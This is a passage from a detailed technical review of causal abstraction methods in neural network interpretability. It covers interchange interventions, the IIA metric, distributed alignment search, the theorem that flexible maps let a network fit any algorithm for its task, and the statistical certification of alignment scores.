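The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to this subtotal. The base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, whose subtotal is 9. Putting that subtotal into the base run should change the output from 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 to 9 + 5 = 14. If copying a particular hidden unit's value from the source run into the base run has this effect, this is some evidence that the unit carries the subtotal. If the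 unit carried only the first number, the output would be 4 + 3 + 5 = 12.

The experimenter does not have to specify what the copied activations mean. In the method of Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the values that the aligned units take on an input represent the value that the variable takes on the same input. This rule fails if two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, in which case the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

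### Scoring many swaps

**Interchange intervention accuracy**, or IIA, is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. For swaps with one source,

IIA = (1/|D|²) · Σ_b Σ_s [N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

Here D is the set of inputs, and the base input *b* and source input *s* each range over D. N(b, s) is the network's output on *b* after copying from *s*, translated into the algorithm's terms, and H(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The square bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 if not. A more general definition weights the swaps by any probability distribution instead of equally.

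If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. High IIA is harder to achieve when the inputs differ. The Stanford AI Lab reports that some networks answer every question correctly but still have imperfect IIA.

The hand-built network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 pairs of base and source inputs. With B1 aligned to H1 and H2 together, IIA is 100%, because copying both units from the source sets *p* = H1 + H2 to its source value and leaves *q* = H3 + H4 unchanged.

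Suppose an experimenter aligns B1 with H1 alone. H1 is 1 when the first pair is (1, 0) and 0 otherwise, so it detects only one of the two ways the pair's values can differ. Copying H1 leaves H2 at its base value. The next table gives *p* after each swap, with a tick where the network's output agrees with the circuit's. The second pairs don't affect the agreement, so the 16 combinations of first pairs cover every case.

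| Source first pair | H1 copied | B1 in the circuit | Base 0, 0 | Base 0, 1 | Base 1, 0 | Base 1, 1 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 ✓ | 1 ✗ | 0 ✓ | 0 ✓ | 3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 ✗ | 1 ✓ | 0 ✗ | 0 ✗ | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 ✓ | 2 ✓ | 1 ✓ | 1 ✓ | 4 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 ✓ | 1 ✗ | 0 ✓ | 0 ✓ | 3 |

Eleven of the 16 combinations match, so IIA is 68.75%. This should be compared with a baseline of 50%. Copying a unit that has no effect would leave the base output unchanged, and the outputs would still match whenever base and source have the same value of B1, which is half the time.

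One of the eleven matches is also suspect. When the source is 1, 0 and the base is 0, 1, both H1 and H2 end up at 1, a state that no input produces. The output is right only because the later layers happen to give the same output for *p* = 2 as for *p* = 1. IIA compares only outputs, so this swap counts as a success.

One could have rejected the alignment before making any swaps, because H1 is 0 on both (0, 0) and (0, 1), while B1 is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No function of H1 can therefore give B1, so the formal condition fails no matter how many outputs agree.

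### Several sources, and sources with swaps of their own

An experimenter can take B1 from one source and B2 from another in the same run. She can also make a *recursive* interchange intervention, in which the source run itself contains a swap. For example, she can run the network on a source while H1 and H2 hold values from a third input, record the second hidden layer, and copy that layer into the base run. In the hand-built network this adds nothing, because every combination of *p* and *q* already occurs on some ordinary input, but in other networks it can produce internal states that no single input would. *Path patching* uses recursive swaps to confine a swap's effect to chosen routes through a network.

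An interchange intervention changes something that matters in the algorithm and checks for the predicted change in output. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, instead replaces activations wherever a hypothesis implies that the replacement should make *no* difference, and measures how much of the network's performance remains. If H1 and H2 carry only whether the first pair matches, their values on 1, 0 should be interchangeable with their values on 0, 1, and in the hand-built network they are. If H1 alone carried B1 and nothing used H2, replacing H2 with its value from any other input should leave the output unchanged, but some replacements change it. The weakness of causal scrubbing is that a hypothesis on which every detail matters permits no replacements, so it passes automatically. An interchange intervention avoids this problem because it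 needs a definite prediction about the output, but it tests only the variables that the experimenter thought to swap.

### Swapping along rotated axes

Copying whole units works only if each variable has units to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how the test can go wrong otherwise. Their example is a close relative of the earlier model that checks whether both of its inputs are 1. The 20-degree rotation runs the other way, and the output unit adds the two hidden units (call them U1 and U2) without undoing it:

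- U1 = 0.94·X1 − 0.34·X2
- U2 = 0.34·X1 + 0.94·X2

The output is "true" if U1 + U2 is more than 1.8. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the source's should give (1, 1) and the answer "true".

| | U1, U2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34, 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| Source | 0.60, 1.28 | 1.88 | true |
| Base with U1 copied from the source | 0.60, 0.94 | 1.54 | false |
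| Base with the first rotated coordinate copied | 0.60, 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Copying U1 fails the test, although the network handles the two inputs separately. For the last row, we rotate the internal states of both runs back to recover their inputs, copy the first coordinate, and rotate forward again. Geiger, Wu and colleagues call this a **distributed interchange intervention**. It performs the translation step of the formal definition on a running network.

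Here we know the angle because somebody built the network. For a trained network, **distributed alignment search**, or DAS, finds a rotation by trial and correction:

1. Train the network on the task, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a layer, and choose how many dimensions of the rotated layer to give each variable of the algorithm.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, and multiply the layer's activations in each run by a rotation matrix R. At first R can be arbitrary.
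4. In the base's rotated activations, overwrite the chosen dimensions with the source's.
5. Multiply by the inverse of R and finish the run.
6. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, adjust R to bring them closer, and repeat with other inputs.

The quantity to be minimised is the cross-entropy loss

loss(R) = − Σ_b Σ_s log P_R(H(b, s))

where P_R(H(b, s)) is the probability that the network gives, after the swap, to the output the algorithm predicts. Only R changes during the search. Strictly, R can be any orthogonal matrix, which allows reflections as well as rotations.

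### What the search found in the equality network

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, with a random vector of numbers for each object. The network solved the task perfectly, even with objects that it had not met in training. They then ran DAS with three algorithms, all of which also solve the task. One computes both equality judgements before comparing them. Another stores only the judgement on the first pair, and the last stores only the identity of the first object and leaves everything else to the final step. Their best scores over the network and subspace sizes they tried were these:

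| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality judgements | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| First pair's judgement only | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

In the first layer, a rotation separated the two judgements and let the researchers change either one with the predicted effect. By the later layers, no rotation could separate the judgements, presumably because the network had begun to combine them. No rotation did much better than chance for the identity of the first object.

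Without a rotation, the results for both judgements in the first layer were much poorer. A search through groups of neighbouring units reached only 0.60, while the neuron-by-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. The search therefore missed better groupings, and there may be a good neuron-by-neuron alignment that nobody found. The 0.60 may also be wrong, because the paper prints the same nine scores for this kind of search in an unrelated experiment on a language model, and one set may be a copying error. The perfect score with the rotation is the best of three runs, measured on the data that the researchers used to fit the rotation.

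A subspace can score perfectly whether it holds the judgement itself or only the inputs needed to compute it. In the hand-built network, copying the inputs X1 and X2 from the source would pass every test for B1, because the next layer would then compute the source's judgement from them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked for this by training a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair's judgement, to see whether that subspace held the identity of the first object. The score was 0.51, about chance, so the subspace apparently held the judgement but not the identities of the objects.

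The same check came out differently for BERT, an early language model. The researchers had further trained it to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs of sentences that differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, they found a perfect alignment in the ninth layer with an algorithm with two variables, one for whether the sentences contain a negation and one for whether the first word entails the second. But a further rotation split the supposed entailment variable almost perfectly (0.98 at best) into the identities of the two words. The swap had succeeded by moving both words at once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues describe the representation as a "data structure" holding two words rather than a record of how they are related.

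They also ran DAS on untrained networks whose accuracy on the equality task was at chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take these results as reassurance that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure, which seems fair for the small networks. The results for the large networks suggest that part of a high score may come from the freedom of the search, a danger that grows once researchers allow non-linear maps.

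### From toy networks to language models

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu et al., 2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a language model, on a price-comparison task. Step 2 of the search was an obstacle because nobody knows in advance how many dimensions a variable occupies, so DAS needed a separate run for each guess. Boundless DAS learns the number along with the rotation. It gives each rotated dimension a weight between 0 and 1 and mixes in the source's value in proportion to that weight. The number of runs therefore no longer grows with the size of the layer. The paper was an early demonstration that the method could work outside toy networks, though Alpaca is now several generations old.

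More recent work compares methods for finding a variable and tries to reduce the computation needed. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) provides common tasks for such comparisons. In *PLOT*, Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) cite it as evidence that DAS is accurate, but point out that researchers have to specify where DAS should search. In a language model, this can mean fitting a new rotation for every plausible layer and word position.

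Their method begins with a rough survey, in which they swap each candidate part of the network between many bases and sources and record how the output probabilities change. They do the same for each variable of the algorithm, then match the two sets of records by *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for pairing up two distributions so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. They search further only in the most promising places. On a multiple-choice task from the benchmark, with Google's Gemma-2-2B model, this came within 3.5 percentage points of DAS without learning any rotation. Using the survey to choose where to apply DAS reduced the running time by a factor of about 20, with similar accuracy. Chang and colleagues score the result on pairs kept out of both the survey and the tuning, which makes their figures easier to trust than scores on training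 data. Their method improves the search, but the final test is still IIA.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used swaps to decide between two algorithms that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B might use to work out which month is six months after August. The model could step around a circle of twelve months, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. The circle seemed more likely because earlier researchers had found that language models represent months in a circle.

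Feucht and colleagues first used DAS at the last word position of the question to locate the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. Just before the main block of units in layer 18, they could swap the starting month with an IIA above 95%. Just after that block, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while IIA for the answer rose to 100%. The model was evidently combining its inputs at this point, though either algorithm would do that.

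Swaps between different tasks were more decisive. The researchers copied the relevant subspace from a run on "6+8=" into a run on a question about months. If the model computes ordinary sums, it should convert the copied 14 and answer "February". For months, it gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers such questions correctly without interference. Across months, weekdays and hours, the success rate was at least 40%. When the researchers copied from a months question into an addition problem, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer "March", but they led to different numbers after the copying, which would not have happened if the model had only stepped around a circle of months.

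These results count strongly against the circle at layer 18. They are weaker evidence that "add, then convert" is a complete account, because a 40% or 60% success rate is far from the perfect match the definition requires, and the proposed algorithm does not include the occasional extra 100.

### Every swap, or a sample of them

The definition of constructive abstraction covers *all* matching interventions, including recursive swaps and swaps from several sources. In a small enough network, one can check many of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a version of the hand-built network in which each of the four objects is one of three shapes, giving 3⁴ = 81 inputs. For each intermediate variable, there are 81² = 6,561 swaps from a single source. There are 81³ = 531,441 swaps that take each variable from its own source. They provide code that verifies the result.

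*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that if all the intervention experiments agree, they prove that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) likewise takes a perfect IIA for every variable to mean that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. Both claims hold if the experimenter has tested every possible intervention, but this is impossible with a language model because the possible prompts are effectively endless. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a high score as support for an alignment on the pairs tested, not as proof of an exact abstraction.

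For the misaligned H1, the measured IIA depends heavily on which base and source inputs the experimenter chooses. If she never uses 0, 1 as the first pair in either the base or the source, nine of the 16 combinations remain, and all nine match. She would report an IIA of 100% for an alignment that scores 68.75% over all inputs, and testing more inputs with the same omission would never reveal the mistake.

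Even with a fair sample, the score is an estimate. After 1,000 random swaps without a failure, a failure rate of about 0.3% is still compatible with the results at 95% confidence. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes that researchers treat IIA the way pollsters treat a vote share. They should first declare which inputs and which interventions the claim is about, and with what probabilities. The true IIA is then the average over that whole population, and the experiment estimates it from *n* random draws. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is off by no more than

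√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), limiting the error to 5 percentage points takes 738 swaps, and limiting it to 1 point takes 18,445.

This guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes *n* in advance. In practice, people watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good, which makes a misleading result more likely. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, ranges that with 95% probability contain the true value at every moment of the experiment, so the researcher can stop at any time. The simplest kind divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. The resulting range is wider, with a margin of 4.6 points after 5,000 swaps, compared with 1.9 in a fixed-size experiment.

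A more sophisticated kind recovers much of the loss. It is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against a candidate value for the true average. She starts with one unit of money and adjusts each bet based on earlier results. If the candidate value is correct, the game is fair, and her chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So if she reaches 20, the researcher can reject that value with 95% confidence. This method rejects wrong values quickly when the results hardly vary, as when nearly every swap matches.

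Asiaee tried both methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. One candidate abstraction kept the 256 units whose activations varied most, out of 512 in a hidden layer. Each test swapped a random selection of these units between two images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the estimated IIA was 99.0%. The betting method certified a true value of at least 90% after 64 tests, while the simpler sequence needed 1,141. When each unit had a 50% chance, the same abstraction scored 68.9%, and no amount of testing would have certified it at 90%. An abstraction's IIA depends on the distribution of interventions, so a score reported without that distribution is hard to interpret.

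The certificate also remains valid when a researcher deliberately looks for failures by drawing suspicious swaps more often than the declared distribution would, provided that she gives each of them correspondingly less weight in the average. If she tests many candidate alignments and reports the best, she has to correct for that, for instance by dividing δ by the number of candidates. DAS adjusts the rotation to raise the score on its training pairs, so a certificate for a learned rotation needs pairs that the search did not use.

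Asiaee is explicit that all this concerns only estimation. If our experimenter had declared a population without 0, 1 as a first pair, the method would correctly certify a near-perfect score for H1 on that population. No sample, however large, can establish whether the population was the right one, though splitting the inputs into regions and scoring each separately can help. Nor can it establish whether the alignment captures how the network works, which depends on which maps the search could use.

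## Which mappings are allowed, and the theorem that any network fits any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses rotations, but the definition of implementation does not require them. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave open which translations belong in the class C. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if C contains every invertible function on each layer of a network, then, under five assumptions, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task.

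### The five assumptions

The theorem concerns the interventions that a swapping experiment can produce, including recursive swaps and swaps from several sources. The alignment map may re-describe each hidden layer in any invertible way, but it must leave the input as it is and take the network's most probable answer as the output. For any algorithm there is then a map under which all these interventions have the predicted effects, provided that:

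1. One could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have a unit to itself, the units come in the same order as the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one unit to spare.
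5. The network solves the task.

Text and digital images meet the first assumption, because each is a finite string of symbols or pixel values. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, almost surely meets the second before training if its activations have unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million random inputs through a trained equality network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same activations. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality does violate the second assumption, because H1 and H2 are both 0 whether the first pair is 0, 0 or 1, 1. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow for some words ever to be the most probable, though earlier researchers found that this is rare in practice.

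The fifth assumption makes the theorem narrower than the slogan "any network fits any algorithm". For example, the theorem doesn't imply that a network that compares prices implements mergesort. It establishes for networks what Putnam claimed for automata with inputs and outputs, that giving the right answers is enough for implementation. This is still a problem, because the interesting disputes are usually about which of several algorithms that give the same answers a system implements.

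### How the proof works

The proof is easiest to follow on the hierarchical equality task with 0s and 1s. We take a network that solves the task and whose hidden layer has different activations for each of the 16 inputs. We number the inputs by reading them as binary, so 1, 1, 0, 1 is 13 and 0, 1, 1, 1 is 7. We want an alignment map under which the hidden layer encodes B1 and B2, the judgements on the two pairs.

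We begin with ordinary runs and re-describe the layer so that every new variable holds the number of the input. The activations for input 13 become (13, 13, 13, ...), and those for input 7 become (7, 7, 7, ...). The first new variable stands for B1 and the second for B2. A 13 in the first variable then means that B1 is 1, because the first pair of input 13 matches, and a 7 there means that B1 is 0.

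With input 13 as the base and input 7 as the source, swapping B1 gives (7, 13, 13, ...). No ordinary run produces a mixed list, so we are free to choose which activations it stands for. In the circuit, B1 is now 0 because of input 7, and B2 is 0 because of input 13, so the answer is 1. We therefore look for activations that no input produces and that make the remaining layers output 1, and we let the mixed list stand for those.

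We do the same for every other mixed list, using new activations each time so that the map stays invertible. We can't run out of new activations, because the third assumption guarantees one suitable setting, and any small enough change to that setting leaves the output the same, so a continuous range of settings around it also works. In a network with several layers, we repeat the construction layer by layer, and the spare units store the algorithm's earlier variables for later use.

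The map contains a table of what the algorithm would do after each swap, so the network needs only distinguishable states and some way of producing each answer. With a different table, the same network implements the circuit that compares A1 with A3.

Putnam's proof about the rock assumes that the rock never returns to the same total state. The new theorem's second assumption, that no two inputs lead to the same activations, is similar. In both cases, once the states are distinct, one can relabel them to suit the algorithm. But Putnam's labels fitted only a single run, so Chalmers could object that they ignored what the rock would have done under other conditions. That objection fails against the new theorem, which covers every swap between every pair of inputs.

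The theorem more closely resembles Chalmers's own repair of Putnam's argument, in which a system with an input memory implements any automaton with the right outputs. A network that loses no information about its input is such a memory. Chalmers hoped to block this construction by dividing the state into components, since each would have to record everything and would soon need more room than any physical system has. In the new proof, each variable can record everything because a real number has infinitely many digits. On an actual computer, an activation stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 values, so it can't hold a different number for each of a million inputs. The theorem is therefore an idealisation, although a layer with thousands of units has plenty of room to spread the records across them.

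Geiger and colleagues consider the theorem a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, and think it probably applies to every causal account of implementation that philosophers had proposed. If so, adding more counterfactuals will not help. The remaining options are to restrict the maps, or to accept the result and explain why it is not a problem.

### What researchers found with flexible maps

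To test whether the maps that the theorem proves exist can be found in practice, Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the units as they are, and the researchers look for the best group of units to stand for each variable. An orthogonal map rotates the layer, as in DAS. The most flexible kind is a *reversible residual network*, or RevNet, a neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output. A RevNet with more layers or more units can express more complicated maps.

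For hierarchical equality, they trained the maps on 1.28 million swaps and scored them on 10,000 others. Maps to single units generally scored lowest. With orthogonal maps, IIA for the two equality judgements fell sharply by the third layer, much as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to 100% in every layer. The drop had seemed to show where the network stops representing the two judgements separately, but it disappears when the map is a RevNet.

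The researchers then tried untrained networks with random weights. The most complex RevNets still reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Their results with language models were even more striking. In the *indirect object identification* task, a text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The candidate algorithm records in one internal variable whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. The researchers looked for this variable in the middle layer of four models from Pythia, a family of small language models whose developers released copies from many stages of training.

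Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a RevNet could align the algorithm with models of all four sizes, and the alignment was perfect for every size before training. The two smallest models scored somewhat worse after training than before, perhaps because their activations had become so alike that the map could no longer extract the necessary information.

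In the largest model, which started to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, an eight-layer RevNet gave a near-perfect IIA at every stage. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Orthogonal maps came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. The researchers repeated the comparison on five copies of the model trained from different random starts. One copy never learned the task, and in another they found no good alignment even with a RevNet, which they suspect was because they had not tuned the search well enough.

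These experiments go beyond the theorem, which requires a network that solves the task. An untrained model does not solve it, and does not implement the algorithm even by the permissive definition, because that definition includes the empty intervention. When nothing is swapped, the map and its inverse cancel, and the model's poor answers are unchanged. IIA can still be perfect because almost all the sampled swaps presumably combine two different texts, and in those cases the map determines the activations that the later layers receive. A flexible map can therefore do the task in place of the model. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA, as the researchers did, exposes this particular problem.

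It does not expose the problem in networks that do solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested this with six objects in three pairs. Let P, Q and R mean that the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. The answer is yes if (P and Q) or (Q and R), which is the same as Q and (P or R). One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" and then combines them with "or", while the other computes Q and "P or R" separately and then combines them with "and".

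The researchers trained one network to run the first algorithm, so that swapping chosen units in its second layer had the effects the algorithm predicts. An orthogonal map gave a perfect IIA for that algorithm and about 75% for its rival. In a network trained on the second algorithm, IIA was perfect for the second and about 65% for the first. When the map was a RevNet, which is more flexible, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the first network and both scored perfectly in the second, so the scores no longer showed which algorithm the researchers had built in.

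The exception was an algorithm for hierarchical equality that stores only the identity of the first object. It stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists if the network meets the assumptions, so the researchers looked for the reason. Even on the swaps used for training, the RevNet never scored above 55%. When they cut the training set from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, it scored over 99% on that smaller set, so it could evidently memorise the small set but not the large one.

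The map for this algorithm was very hard to learn, probably because the network had nearly merged inputs that differ only in which objects they contain, and the map would have had to separate them again. In the third layer, the closest pair of inputs with the same two equality judgements lay about 0.0003 apart on average over ten repeats, while the closest pair with different judgements lay about 0.015 apart. For most of the other algorithms, a RevNet learned a good map without much difficulty, so the experiments only partly support Geiger and colleagues' conclusion that the maps guaranteed by the theorem are very hard to learn.

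### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious remedy is to go back to linear maps. The proof works only if the map can send each mixed list anywhere, and a rotation can't do that, because its effect on a few states fixes its effect on all their combinations. Many researchers have taken this route. For instance, in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) learn which part of a language model's activations carries a variable, and they use only linear maps because a match under a non-linear map would show less.

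A restriction on the allowed mappings needs a better justification than avoiding an unwelcome theorem. The usual one is the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks store each variable along its own direction in activation space, or in its own flat subspace. This is plausible because each layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Neuroscientists often rely on a similar argument when they use linear regression to relate recordings to models. But networks also apply non-linear functions at every layer, and nothing guarantees that they store everything linearly.

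The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and update a single internal state. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences. According to Geiger and colleagues, the direction of a vector stored which symbol had occurred, and its order of magnitude stored the position. Suppose the three positions have sizes 100, 10 and 1. The sequence A, B, A then adds up to 101 along the direction for A and 10 along the direction for B. Any position can contribute to any direction, depending on its symbol, so no rotation can give the third symbol its own subspace. The larger contributions have to be removed before the third symbol can be read, like the outer layers of an onion, so the researchers called these "onion" representations.

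Other supposed counterexamples are weaker. Researchers first reported that a language model trained on the board game Othello stored the board non-linearly, but later work found a linear description. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions, but Sutter and colleagues note that a common reading of the hypothesis allows multidimensional features as long as they add and scale in the right way. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but most researchers search only with linear maps, which could miss such variables.

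Linearity therefore works better as a working assumption than as part of the definition. If C contained only linear maps, a recurrent network that stores each symbol and later retrieves it would not count as implementing that algorithm, merely because of the format it stores them in. The networks with a built-in algorithm are also weaker evidence for linear maps than they seem, because they were trained to keep each variable in its own units, where a linear map was bound to find it. Requiring linearity also doesn't remove all false positives.

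### Charging for complexity

If simple maps are more convincing than complicated ones, perhaps complexity should count against an alignment without ruling it out. The Pythia results give this idea some support, since simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. Measuring the simplest map that works would have shown this change, while the score with an eight-layer RevNet hardly moved.

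Researchers had already had much the same argument about *probes*, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable itself, even if the network doesn't use it. Some researchers proposed also testing each probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it could memorise, and others have since applied this control to causal abstraction. Two other proposals were to report a probe's accuracy and complexity together, and to measure how many bits it takes to describe the labels with the probe's help.

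None of these settled the matter, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to settle it for alignment maps either. They call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another format, but without the restriction to linear maps, there is no rule for how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies.

The circuit M* raises a further difficulty. It stores the final answer and not the judgement on the second pair, but the translation that recovers the judgement is a single XNOR gate, which any reasonable penalty on complexity would allow. Someone who thinks that M* does not run the XNOR algorithm must object to the translation for some other reason.

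### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is a table, so it is useless for inputs that are not in it. It therefore seems natural to require that an alignment found on some inputs also hold on others. Sutter and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a central part, and they call their theorem a form of extreme overfitting.

Whether a RevNet can find an alignment in a network that has learned nothing depends partly on how new the test inputs are. In the main experiments, the test swaps differed from the training swaps, and the RevNets still succeeded on such networks. In the Pythia experiments, however, the same names appeared in the training and test sets. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, they could no longer find an alignment for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, a RevNet still gave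 a perfect IIA, and an orthogonal map gave a reasonably high one.

This is the most encouraging result in the paper, because it separates a model that can do the task from one that can't, without forbidding non-linear maps. But it comes from a single test with a single algorithm. The researchers did not run a comparable test on the networks with a built-in algorithm, so it is unclear whether generalisation would separate the right algorithm from a rival when the network solves the task. Researchers also have to decide which changes to the inputs an alignment should generalise to. New names are an obvious choice for a task about names, but an alignment that correctly describes how the model handles ordinary English sentences might fail on new languages or much longer texts.

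### Natural parts and independent meanings

Philosophers have suggested other kinds of restriction, such as requiring the parts of the system that carry the algorithm's variables to be *natural*, in a sense that excludes arbitrary collections of states. The mixed lists in the proof would surely fail this test, since only our choice unites the activations they stand for. But it is hard to define naturalness without already knowing how the system works. A rotated axis in a trained network, for example, mixes many units, and it would also have looked arbitrary if the swapping experiments had not succeeded.

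The other suggestion is to start with what a system's internal states mean and allow only maps that respect those meanings. Geiger and colleagues set out three conditions for a state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. In the proof, every variable carries information about everything in the input, so the first condition excludes no maps. If "use" means that intervening on the variable changes the output as the algorithm predicts, the second condition is also met.

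The third condition makes it hard to say when a network misrepresents something. Suppose a network treats one pair of different objects as if they matched, and so gives a wrong answer. Another algorithm, with a variable that has the same exception built in, fits the network exactly, and under that algorithm there is no error. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm although it fits less well. So an account that derives meaning from causal role can't be what restricts the maps, and a philosopher who wants to use meaning to restrict them needs an independent source of it. Geiger and colleagues point out that either suggestion appeals to something beyond the facts about intervention that causal abstraction was meant to rely on.

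### Accepting the theorem and asking for predictions

Geiger and colleagues are inclined to keep the permissive notion, under which a system implements an algorithm whenever *some* translation makes the interventions match, with no limit on C. As with M*, their reason is that for any change we make to the algorithm, some operation on the network has the predicted effect, and operations on different variables do not disturb each other. They say that by this standard the permissive notion "looks impeccable".

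They even see a constructive use for the theorem. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and researchers have usually presented such results as good news because they let us infer internal structure from successful behavior. The new proof could also, at least in principle, serve as a recipe for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm.

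They deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. They find it hard to imagine what more we could ask if we cared only about one fixed set of inputs and outputs, for one artifact at one moment. But we almost always see only a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it will do elsewhere, or after further training, and often we can't say exactly where the task ends. An explanation is good if it helps with these questions, so among the many algorithms that a network implements, the ones worth citing are those that predict behavior nobody has observed yet.

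Whether an algorithm does this depends on how the network implements it. When new inputs arrive, such as arrows in place of faces, the network itself must set the right variable to the right value. Geiger and colleagues expect this to happen when the variables correspond to parts "native to how the system works", and doubt it will when the correspondence is foreign to the system. The table in the proof is an extreme case of a foreign correspondence. To add a row for an arrow, we would have to consult the algorithm ourselves, so we could not use the table to predict whether the network would handle the arrow correctly. Geiger and colleagues do not expect one class of maps to suit every purpose. The right restrictions may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

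This answers Curtis-Trudel's worry about explanations, but the word "implements" no longer separates the algorithm that explains a system's behavior from others that can be mapped onto it. A laptop that runs selection sort would also implement mergesort under some strange map, if it meets the theorem's assumptions. We could still explain its slowness by selection sort, because that algorithm, unlike mergesort, lets us correctly predict how the running time grows with longer lists. On this view, asking which algorithm a network *really* runs means asking which one explains its behavior best, and the answer depends partly on what the person asking wants to predict. It does not depend on the observer in Searle's sense, because choosing a map cannot make a prediction come true.

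Some evidence supports the proposal. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps to locate causal variables in language models, then used those variables to predict the models' behavior on altered versions of a task. One such task is to say whether a price lies between two numbers. Changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira doesn't affect the comparison, but it could cause a model to make mistakes. The variables helped to predict the models' behavior even on variants where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they had matched the new input to an algorithm they already used.

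These results support the claim that an alignment can be informative about inputs it was not fitted on. Huang and colleagues tested only linear maps, so the results do not show that linear maps are the right choice. The closest thing to a comparison is the experiment with unfamiliar names, where the non-linear map generalized better than the linear one.

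## False positives when mappings are kept simple

Restricting the search to linear maps blocks the proof that any network fits any algorithm for its task. But a linear map can still falsely indicate that the network uses a variable. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a thought experiment about English grammar.

A competent language model continues "The key next to the counter" with "is" and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". Suppose that shifting the activations of some layer in a particular direction makes a plural verb more likely. Suppose also that we add a neuron to that layer that takes the value −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. If the new neuron has no outgoing connections, the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original on every input.

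Consider an absurd algorithm that gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The model does not follow this rule, but a swap can make it look as if it did. Suppose we describe the layer's state by two numbers, the value of the gender neuron and the position along the verb-number direction, where negative means singular. Let "man" be (−1, −0.5) and "woman" be (1, −0.5). A rotation can make the diagonal between the two axes a single variable. Copying the woman's position along this diagonal into the man's run adds 1 to both numbers, giving (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes plural, as the absurd algorithm predicts.

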